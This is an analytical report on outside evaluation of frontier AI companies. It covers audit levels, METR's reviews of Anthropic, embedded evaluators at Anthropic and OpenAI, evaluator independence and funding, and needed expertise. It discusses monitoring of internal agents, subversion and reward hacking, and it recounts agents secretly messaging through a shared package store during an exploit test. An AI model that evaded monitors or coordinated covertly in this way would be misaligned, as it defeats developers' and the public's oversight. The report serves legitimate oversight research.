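- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
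- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also considers risks across the whole company, including those from internal deployment and from the way managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 removes more of the remaining assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
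- AAL-4 would be continuous and would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the conclusions. It isn't feasible yet either.

The level grades the audit rather than the company, so readers should trust a damning report at AAL-2 more than a favorable one at AAL-1.

AAL-4 is out of reach because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the logs are complete, that the model she is testing is the one the company uses, and that she has been told about every training run. Records of how the company allocates its computing power could help reveal a large hidden run, which would leave a gap in them, but the company keeps those records too. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research and early trials to make the two upper levels possible.

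METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an examiner still has to take on trust even when a company is helpful. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a critical review by one of its own teams, and samples of raw data from its alignment tests. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. It later published the questions but not the answers. Its follow-up questions included how accurate Anthropic's monitors were and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

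This access improved both Anthropic's report and METR's opinion of it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR also judged the redactions reasonable. But it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and its staff did not expect the method to work against a developer that tried to game it.

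For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers resolved some of METR's objections. They also showed that one experiment, on the model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. METR became slightly less worried about the result and slightly more inclined to think that other experiments contained undetected errors, conclusions that a reader could not have drawn from the public report.

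Access also could not make up for evidence that Anthropic had never collected. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to be dangerous on its own. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR used the same redacted passages and answers again for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which dealt with the danger of AI taking over AI research.

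### Working inside the company

In these reviews, METR asked questions and Anthropic decided how to answer them. An embedded evaluator can look for some of the answers herself. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, propose giving her access comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior researchers on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Their study lists seven questions the evaluator and developer have to settle.

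| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuously |
| When do they work? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
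| On what terms? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Settle all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No formal route, a senior employee, the board, a government | To the employee, then the board, and to a government if both fail |

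All three recommended subjects depend on a company's live systems. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the agents' important activity, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour and whether anybody follows up. They would also test whether agents can get round the restrictions on them. For alignment, they would look for deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) at every stage of a model's life.

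Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must then tell them. This is one of the less conspicuous recommendations, but it may matter most in practice. It would make the company justify a refusal, whereas under most existing arrangements the evaluator has to persuade the company to agree. Evaluators could also learn something from a pattern of weak excuses.

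Evaluators began with small exercises, such as METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The Hugging Face investigation was harder because the three investigators had to reconstruct past events. They had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

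More access would have solved only part of this. The investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not change one condition, run it again and see whether the behaviour disappeared. That is the usual way to check an explanation of why a system did something. Without it, their account of the agents' motives rests on records of what the agents did and wrote. They had trouble reading those records because they had too few people and too little time, and more files would have made this worse. Outsiders have sometimes had less than a week with a model before its release, and sometimes more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the specific system and repeat the ones that go wrong.

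METR has had a six-person team inside Anthropic since October, which is the closest thing so far to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Dario Amodei has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. The terms seem to have improved late in the negotiations. A Reuters report carried by CNA says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had recently become more open.

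Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and have roughly the same rights to publish as METR, which is in the top tier and has much wider access. New evaluators can earn trust gradually, but Anthropic decides when they have earned it. The company says it will consider moving SecureBio up after it finishes reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

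Even the top tier has limits. CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the same three categories as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture, the basic design of the model. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who rely on reading that reasoning would need to know. METR could still take the change into account if it were only removed from the report, but not if METR never learned of it. Customer data is much easier to leave out of an assessment of internal risks.

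### OpenAI's November agreements

The four arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower than the employee-like access Sam Altman pledged in September, and they differ a good deal from one another.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. At first Apollo will see selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and will talk to some of the researchers. It will publish two reports. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of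 technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will see some of those tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the models whose use outsiders cannot observe. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report.

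METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and what the monitors flagged. METR chooses what to investigate within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this first assessment is less extensive than METR proposed in October. The two organisations have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the monitors. Goodfire, the fourth partner, says it has "deep access" but gives the fewest details.

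These terms differ most from the September pledge in how evaluators may deal with staff. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Without those messages, an evaluator sees the company's signed safety assessment but may miss the debate that preceded it.

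Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, for example, Apollo could use the logs to establish this. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

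Such a rule is defensible because the engineer might be mistaken or describing a different run, and because a formal statement commits the company in a way that a chat over lunch doesn't. But when evaluators request attestation, they also reveal to OpenAI what they have heard, and in a small team it may be obvious who told them. An engineer who remembers the dismissals in October may decide to say nothing about the monitor.

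OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for checking its safety claims. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

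The first part of the reply is fair. Nobody has settled how an evaluator should work inside an AI company, and starting with trials is sensible. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, since "employee-like" is a fairly clear standard. Anthropic had also announced a broader arrangement a month earlier. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. That may be accurate, because the accord's commitments are weaker than his pledge.

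The agreements have useful features that some of the harshest criticism overlooks. METR will be able to examine checkpoints from a frontier training run, which tests of finished models leave out. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is right that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what evaluators see. But if the refusals turn out to be few and minor, the critics will have been too pessimistic.

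### What developers fear

Developers have four main reasons for limiting evaluators' access, and the demand on staff time is the easiest to deal with. Employees have to take time from other work to answer evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that lawyers don't have to start afresh each time, and a named employee to coordinate each review. The danger is that the coordinator becomes the only person evaluators can talk to. METR's experience with Anthropic's risk reports suggests that the company also benefits from the review.

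Trade secrets are a more serious matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, vetting them, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a rival. These measures seem reasonable. They also suggest that the company could supervise evaluators' work, which is riskier because staff will be less frank while being watched and the company will learn which files interest the evaluators.

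Security partly favors working on site, because a remote evaluator needs a copy of sensitive files or a connection that someone might attack. In August 2026, METR reported two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably cite the incidents as a reason not to send its weights to a small non-profit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote work that goes deeper than black-box testing. These safeguards would help evaluators who can't work on site in San Francisco.

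Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them, even by accident, and make the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any workable system has to protect both sides. An evaluator using a company laptop on a company network can't easily hide her questions, so the arrangement that best protects the developer may leave the test most exposed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a possible solution, a trial by Google DeepMind and AVERI in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This solves the problem for tests that consist of prompts, but it helps less when an evaluator needs to read logs or interview an engineer.

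Legal exposure is the hardest concern to resolve. An evaluator may find evidence of wrongdoing, and a court may later order her to hand over her notes. OpenAI has particular reason to worry, because California's attorney general sued it in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That may be partly why it wants a say in how evaluators report what its staff say. Charnock and colleagues recommend clear procedures for publication, redaction and court orders. These would reduce surprises for both sides, but damaging findings could still harm the developer. A developer can fairly ask for time to fix a security hole before an evaluator describes it in public, but it has a much weaker claim to stop her from recording that its managers knew about the hole and left it open.

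## Independence and funding: who pays, how, and how much

Even an evaluator with a desk at an AI company, a company laptop and a right to publish can decide to leave something out. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind two new state laws on evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that people who do the job tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

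An examiner is independent if it is free of four ties to the company it examines: ownership, pay, other business, and past or future employment. The ownership tie exists if the company owns or governs the examiner, or if the examiner holds shares in the company. Pay means money, or anything worth money, that the company gives for the work and could withhold next time. Other business means anything else the examiner sells to the company or alongside it. The employment tie affects people who used to work for the company or would like to.

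An examiner with ties to the developer has something to lose by writing an honest report. Those ties don't prove that her report is biased, but readers can't tell from the text whether it is.

Employment is the hardest tie to avoid, because so many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so a ban on former employees would exclude her. Future jobs are probably the greater worry, since an examiner who hopes to join a company has a reason to go easy on it now. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. He mentions Dean Ball, who announced in June that he was joining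 OpenAI as head of strategic futures. Ball was one of many co-authors on a January paper by Brundage and colleagues about how to audit such companies. Nothing suggests that he had the job in mind at the time, but readers in January couldn't have known that he would join OpenAI. The paper recommends cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction.

### The arithmetic of auditee-pays

In an auditee-pays arrangement, the examined company chooses and pays its examiner, as is usual in financial audits. Suppose an auditor finds that a client deserves to fail. If she fails it, the client will go elsewhere and her firm will lose $5 million in future fees. If she passes it and someone later discovers that the pass was false, the firm will pay a $20 million penalty.

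The honest report costs the firm $5 million for certain. The false pass costs it $20 million if it is discovered. The honest report is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the false pass has an expected cost of $2 million, which is $3 million less than the honest report.

If lawmakers raised the penalty to $50 million, the break-even chance of discovery would fall to 10 per cent. But a firm can't lose more than it has. For a small evaluator with assets of $8 million, any larger fine is in effect an $8 million fine, so honesty is more profitable only when the chance of discovery is above 62.5 per cent. Heavy penalties therefore deter a large consultancy more than a specialist non-profit.

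Lenient evaluations of the worst AI risks are also likely to go undiscovered, because these events are rare. If an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when the evidence points to 1 in 50, her estimate will still look fine in the 49 years out of 50 when nothing happens. A company with false accounts tends to run out of cash sooner or later, which exposes its auditor, but a lenient AI evaluator may never be found out if the developer is lucky.

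Shrinking the $5 million that an auditor loses by failing a client is more promising. If someone other than the client assigns auditors at random, a failing verdict no longer affects whether the auditor gets its next job. The loss drops to zero, and even a small chance of discovery is enough to favour honesty. Pooled payment, in which companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, does much less by itself, because a client that still picks its auditor can still drop one that fails it, and that auditor loses the same $5 million. Pooling is useful mainly alongside random assignment, because it stops a client from paying a friendly auditor a bonus or withholding a strict one's fee.

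An auditor with no reason to lie may still be lazy. If a thorough examination costs $1 million more than a superficial one, an auditor on a fixed fee saves that money by doing the superficial one. Being thorough makes financial sense only if the chance of getting caught is at least 5 per cent, so somebody has to check a sample of the work.

The analysis so far is unfair to most auditors because it leaves out motives other than money. Many would give up a client before signing something false. But when the audited company pays the auditor, the public depends on auditors doing this every time, at their own expense.

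### What Andersen had to lose

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron did not own Andersen, but the two companies had three other strong ties. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron also hired many of its finance staff from Andersen, including its chief accounting officer.

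In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They kept it, and an internal email about the meeting shows that they thought its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and soon after the meeting Andersen removed him from Enron matters. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits over several years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

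In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. Nearly all of its 85,000 staff had to find other employers. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Even with a modest chance of discovery, the risk of such a loss should have outweighed the $52 million a year Enron paid in fees. One explanation is that the partners closest to Enron owed much of their standing to that account, while thousands of colleagues shared the harm from the firm's collapse. If so, any analysis of auditors' incentives has to weigh the gains and losses for the people who run the audit as well as for the firm.

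One scandal doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies and found no significant link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and concern for their reputation outweighed the fees. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but few have ever been sued over an overly favorable report.

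### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment terms change what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to test what would happen if plants did neither.

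The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new terms:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers took independent measurements at both groups of plants to check the auditors' reports.

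Under the old terms, false reporting was routine. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are air pollutants such as soot and dust. The independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of terms were more truthful at the plants with the new ones, so better recruits can't explain the improvement.

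The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) across the pollutants measured. This modest reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The plants received the new terms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each term contributed. It does show that the same people, with the same training, will report different things when their pay and next job depend on different people.

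An AI version would have far fewer developers and evaluators to match. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all do the same job, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their evaluators specialise. It would be pointless for a lottery to assign SecureBio's biologists to test whether a model is undermining its monitors. A realistic draw might have two or three candidates for each job. It would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient of them, but the developer would soon know all its likely examiners and could offer any of them a job or unrelated work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has already warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

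AI evaluators' work is also harder to check. An engineer can check a chimney reading by returning with the same instrument, but when two teams disagree about whether a model is inclined to deceive people, neither has a true reading to settle the question. A bonus for agreement might lead evaluators to guess what the other team will say. A second team could still repeat some of the work, for example by rerunning a test or confirming that a monitor had missed an agent's activity. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, which would be a looser version of the engineers' return visits.

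Bauer-Kahan's evaluators also worry about whether they will be given access again, and a central fund can't fix that. A developer that can no longer choose and pay its evaluator can still be slow to hand over files, so random assignment would need to come with a right of access.

The cleaner air in Gujarat depended on a regulator that could punish the worst polluters. American AI evaluators have no such regulator to back them, so Gujarat's approach is more likely to make their reports more truthful than to make AI companies' conduct safer.

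### Six ways to pay an evaluator

Developers, governments and donors have several alternatives to the direct fee, and other industries have tried most of them.

| Model | Who can cut off the money | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The examined company | Financial auditors, credit-rating agencies | The company can hire somebody gentler next time |
| Philanthropy | Donors | METR | Donors may lose interest or have stakes in developers |
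| Industry levy | Whoever sets the levy | US nuclear and bank regulators | Large payers may gain influence |
| State budget | Government and legislature | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Funding and priorities change with politics |
| Insurer | Insurance companies | US crash-test ratings for cars | Insurers care about the losses they cover |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Gujarat experiment | Contributors may control the fund or leave it |

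Direct fees are quick to arrange and need no new institution. But Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that such fees could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, where bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 crash. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, which would make shopping harder, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay.

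With an industry levy, companies still provide the money but can't refuse to pay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the businesses it regulates, yet a reactor operator can't dismiss its inspector. The levy fails if a company can choose its overseer. Before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that supervised savings banks, relied on fees from those banks. Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. By the time the bank failed in 2008, the agency had known about its serious weaknesses for years but hadn't forced it to fix them. An AI levy could create the same problem if developers could choose between oversight bodies that needed their fees.

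Insurers have a better motive than most payers, because they lose money when an examiner misses something. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have embarrassed many carmakers. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, and most of the harm from a disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer would fall on people who aren't the insurer's customers. It also isn't settled which AI losses insurers may exclude, and until it is, they have little reason to pay for expensive tests.

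If the state pays the examiner, the company has no part in the transaction. But the examiner then depends on ministers, who may want a national champion to succeed or may lose interest. Charitable money arrives faster and comes with fewer rules, but a donor can stop giving at any time.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a pooled fund, which leaves open whether contributions would be voluntary or compulsory. If they are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can stop contributing. That would repeat the $5 million problem on a larger scale, because every evaluator loses money when the fund shrinks. A compulsory levy would solve this. The fund would also need managers from outside the industry and the power to assign evaluators to companies. This combination comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it would need legislation.

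### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's Faculty. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty would red-team its models, test safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in developing such work by 2031, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

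The $1bn figure is a forecast of investment, not a contract price, so it doesn't show what Accenture will earn from the evaluations. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts it at roughly $200 million a year from each side and compares that with Accenture's revenue of $18.72 billion in a single quarter. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would be less than 0.3 per cent of the firm's annual revenue. Losing the contract would barely affect Accenture's finances, so on pay alone the firm is harder to intimidate than a small evaluator with one or two large clients. The people at Faculty may feel more pressure, as the partners on the Enron account did, because Accenture bought the business only in March 2026 and this is now one of its most prominent jobs.

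Accenture's other business with Anthropic ties the two companies together much more strongly. They formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) also announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture makes money by helping large companies adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would damage that business. Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That deal gives Accenture another product to offer if Claude falls out of favour, but it would face the same conflict of interest if it began evaluating OpenAI, as its agreement with Anthropic allows.

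On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. The letter sets minimum conditions, three of which concern the evaluator's ties to frontier companies: the companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no "other significant commercial business" with each other, and no reward should depend on the evaluator's findings. It also calls for funding that evaluators can still rely on after an unfavorable report.

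Accenture meets the ownership condition, since Anthropic neither owns nor governs it, but it plainly fails the condition on other business. Nothing in the announcement makes Accenture's fee depend on its findings, but the auditor in the worked example had no such clause in her contract either, and she still wanted the client to come back. Whether Accenture can count on its funding after a harsh report depends on how easily Anthropic can end the contract or give the next assignment to someone else.

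Some of the letter's signatories run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, including Transluce, AVERI and FAR.AI. A rule against other business suits them, since a small research group has fewer commercial interests to give up. That is a reason to examine the rule on its merits, and the case for it is reasonably strong. Enron, for example, paid its auditor more for consulting than for the audit.

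Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the work is too important and urgent to wait for a better funding system, though in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times). It had proposed this in June, in its Advanced AI Framework (The Tribune, *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Until such funding is available, it will use different arrangements with different evaluators, some of which, such as METR, would cover their own costs (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*). Anthropic says it chose Accenture for the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

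Urgency is a good reason to pay an evaluator directly while no fund exists, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator had to be a business partner. Accenture does have the knowledge that Anthropic values, but it gets that knowledge from the same work that creates the conflict of interest. A month later Anthropic published its conditions for evaluators of frontier models, including economic and operational independence from the company (Infobae). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes this as having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, which accounts for a fraction of one per cent of its revenue. It might be right under the wording of the condition, which suggests that the condition should mention an evaluator's other business with the company.

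The best safeguard in Anthropic's plan is the use of several evaluators. If Accenture and METR examined the same monitoring system and only METR found a flaw, Accenture would be embarrassed. Such comparisons would make a poor evaluation more likely to be discovered, much as the engineers' return visits did in Gujarat. This works only if the evaluators' assignments overlap, and a company trying to get the most from its evaluators will be tempted to give each a separate subject.

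### METR and its donors

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks at AI companies, according to its *Featured Research* page. Donors pay for the work, and METR refuses gifts made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Its rule on gifts seems to have become stricter. An older post by its founder, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, appears to describe a policy that allowed some donations from these employees if none came from senior decision-makers and the total was less than half of METR's funding.

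METR does accept help in kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of a model. METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that companies had provided "compute credits to support evaluation research" as early as its first pilots. Free tokens count as pay under the definition above, but they matter less than a fee because METR could use donors' money to buy tokens for released models if a company stopped providing free ones. It couldn't buy access to unreleased models, so it depends on developers for its most important work.

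METR meets the forum's conditions much better than Accenture does. No developer owns it, nobody pays it more for a kinder report, and Anthropic can't cut its budget to punish a harsh one. The closest it comes to having other business with developers is advising them on their safety policies. It also reviews risk reports that companies write under such policies, and an examiner who helped shape a policy may be slow to notice its flaws. METR can reduce this problem by keeping the two jobs separate. It already does something similar at Anthropic, where the embedded team doesn't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects (Clubic).

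Critics have focused on the donors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reports. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In September the writer Kevin Bass claimed, in a post that drew millions of views, that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund charities that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities Bass named, says the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

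Even if Bass were right about where the money came from, he would still have to show that it affected METR's reports. METR's November finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration is some evidence that it did not, though not very strong. The general worry is still sound, because a foundation with a large stake in a developer loses money if a damning report lowers the developer's value, and an evaluator that relies on the foundation has a reason to care about that loss. METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports (METR). A list of its largest donors and their holdings in AI companies would let readers judge this conflict.

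Donations are also unreliable because they follow public attention, which was unusually high in 2026. A non-profit that hires 50 people after a year of alarming incidents may have to lay them off after two quiet years, possibly just as its work is becoming most useful.

### How much money there is

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its earlier support was much smaller. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, promised about $38 million for Project Canary, to be shared between RAND and METR (RAND, 2024). Protos doubles the $71 million to get $142 million a year, but the commitments may cover several years. Spread over two years, they would come to about $35 million a year.

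The UK AI Security Institute gave its budget as about £66 million a year in 2025, and it can also use public supercomputers. CAISI, its American counterpart, has had much less. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up, which could not have paid for even one large embedded team at each of the main developers. Both governments may have provided more money since the incidents of summer 2026.

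Developers spend far more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. METR's commitments amount to 1.4 per cent of that, and such spending has since grown.

Comparisons like these show that evaluators are small, but not how much funding they need. A sufficient budget would pay for a permanent team at every frontier developer, because a team that visits one company at a time leaves the others unwatched. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's industry would benefit from larger audits, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had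 the same trouble with far less material than a whole company produces.

The budget would also have to cover the evaluators' own computing, so that they don't depend on free tokens from AI companies. It would need to pay for secure offices, lawyers in case a company disputes a finding, and someone to repeat a sample of the work. An evaluator also needs a reserve large enough to survive the loss of a major donor or client, so that it can publish a harsh report without worrying about losing funding.

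Independent oversight of five AI developers might cost roughly $100 million a year, plus a one-time $100 million for a year's reserve. This assumes 20 evaluators at each developer, costing $600,000 each per year including overheads, or $60 million in total. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $12 million, and computing, security and legal costs might add another $30 million. All these inputs are guesses, and teams of 40 would raise the annual total to about $170 million if computing, security and legal costs stayed the same. METR's $71 million would cover only about eight months of even the smaller programme, and METR has other research to pay for.

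Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $2 billion between them over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $400 million a year, about four times the cost of the smaller programme. The industry could afford proper examination of all its leading companies. At present, if its money reaches evaluators at all, it mostly does so through contracts that the companies control.

Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised (Business Standard), so more funding would not enlarge its team right away.

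## Expertise: the skills and staff the work requires

The work takes a mix of skills that hardly anyone has in full, which helps explain METR's hiring trouble. Expertise in this field means being able to choose a test that could prove a developer's claim wrong, carry it out, and notice when the result is misleading. It has at least seven parts: eliciting a model's full ability, experimental design and statistics, machine-learning engineering, security, knowledge of the hazard itself, organisational audit, and interviewing. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what each is for, including the one outside its scope.

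### Seven skills in one investigation

Elicitation means getting a model to do the best it can. An evaluator who prompts a model badly or gives it poor tools will conclude that it can't do something it can. The agents in the attack were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Wijk and colleagues found that together they reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, so an evaluator who tested them one at a time would have underestimated them.

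The investigators needed statistics as soon as OpenAI handed over evidence. The first batch was about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This batch couldn't show how common the behaviour was, because it left out agents that saw the message board and did nothing worse. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen only because the agent had used the main board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one, to estimate how much activity their collection missed.

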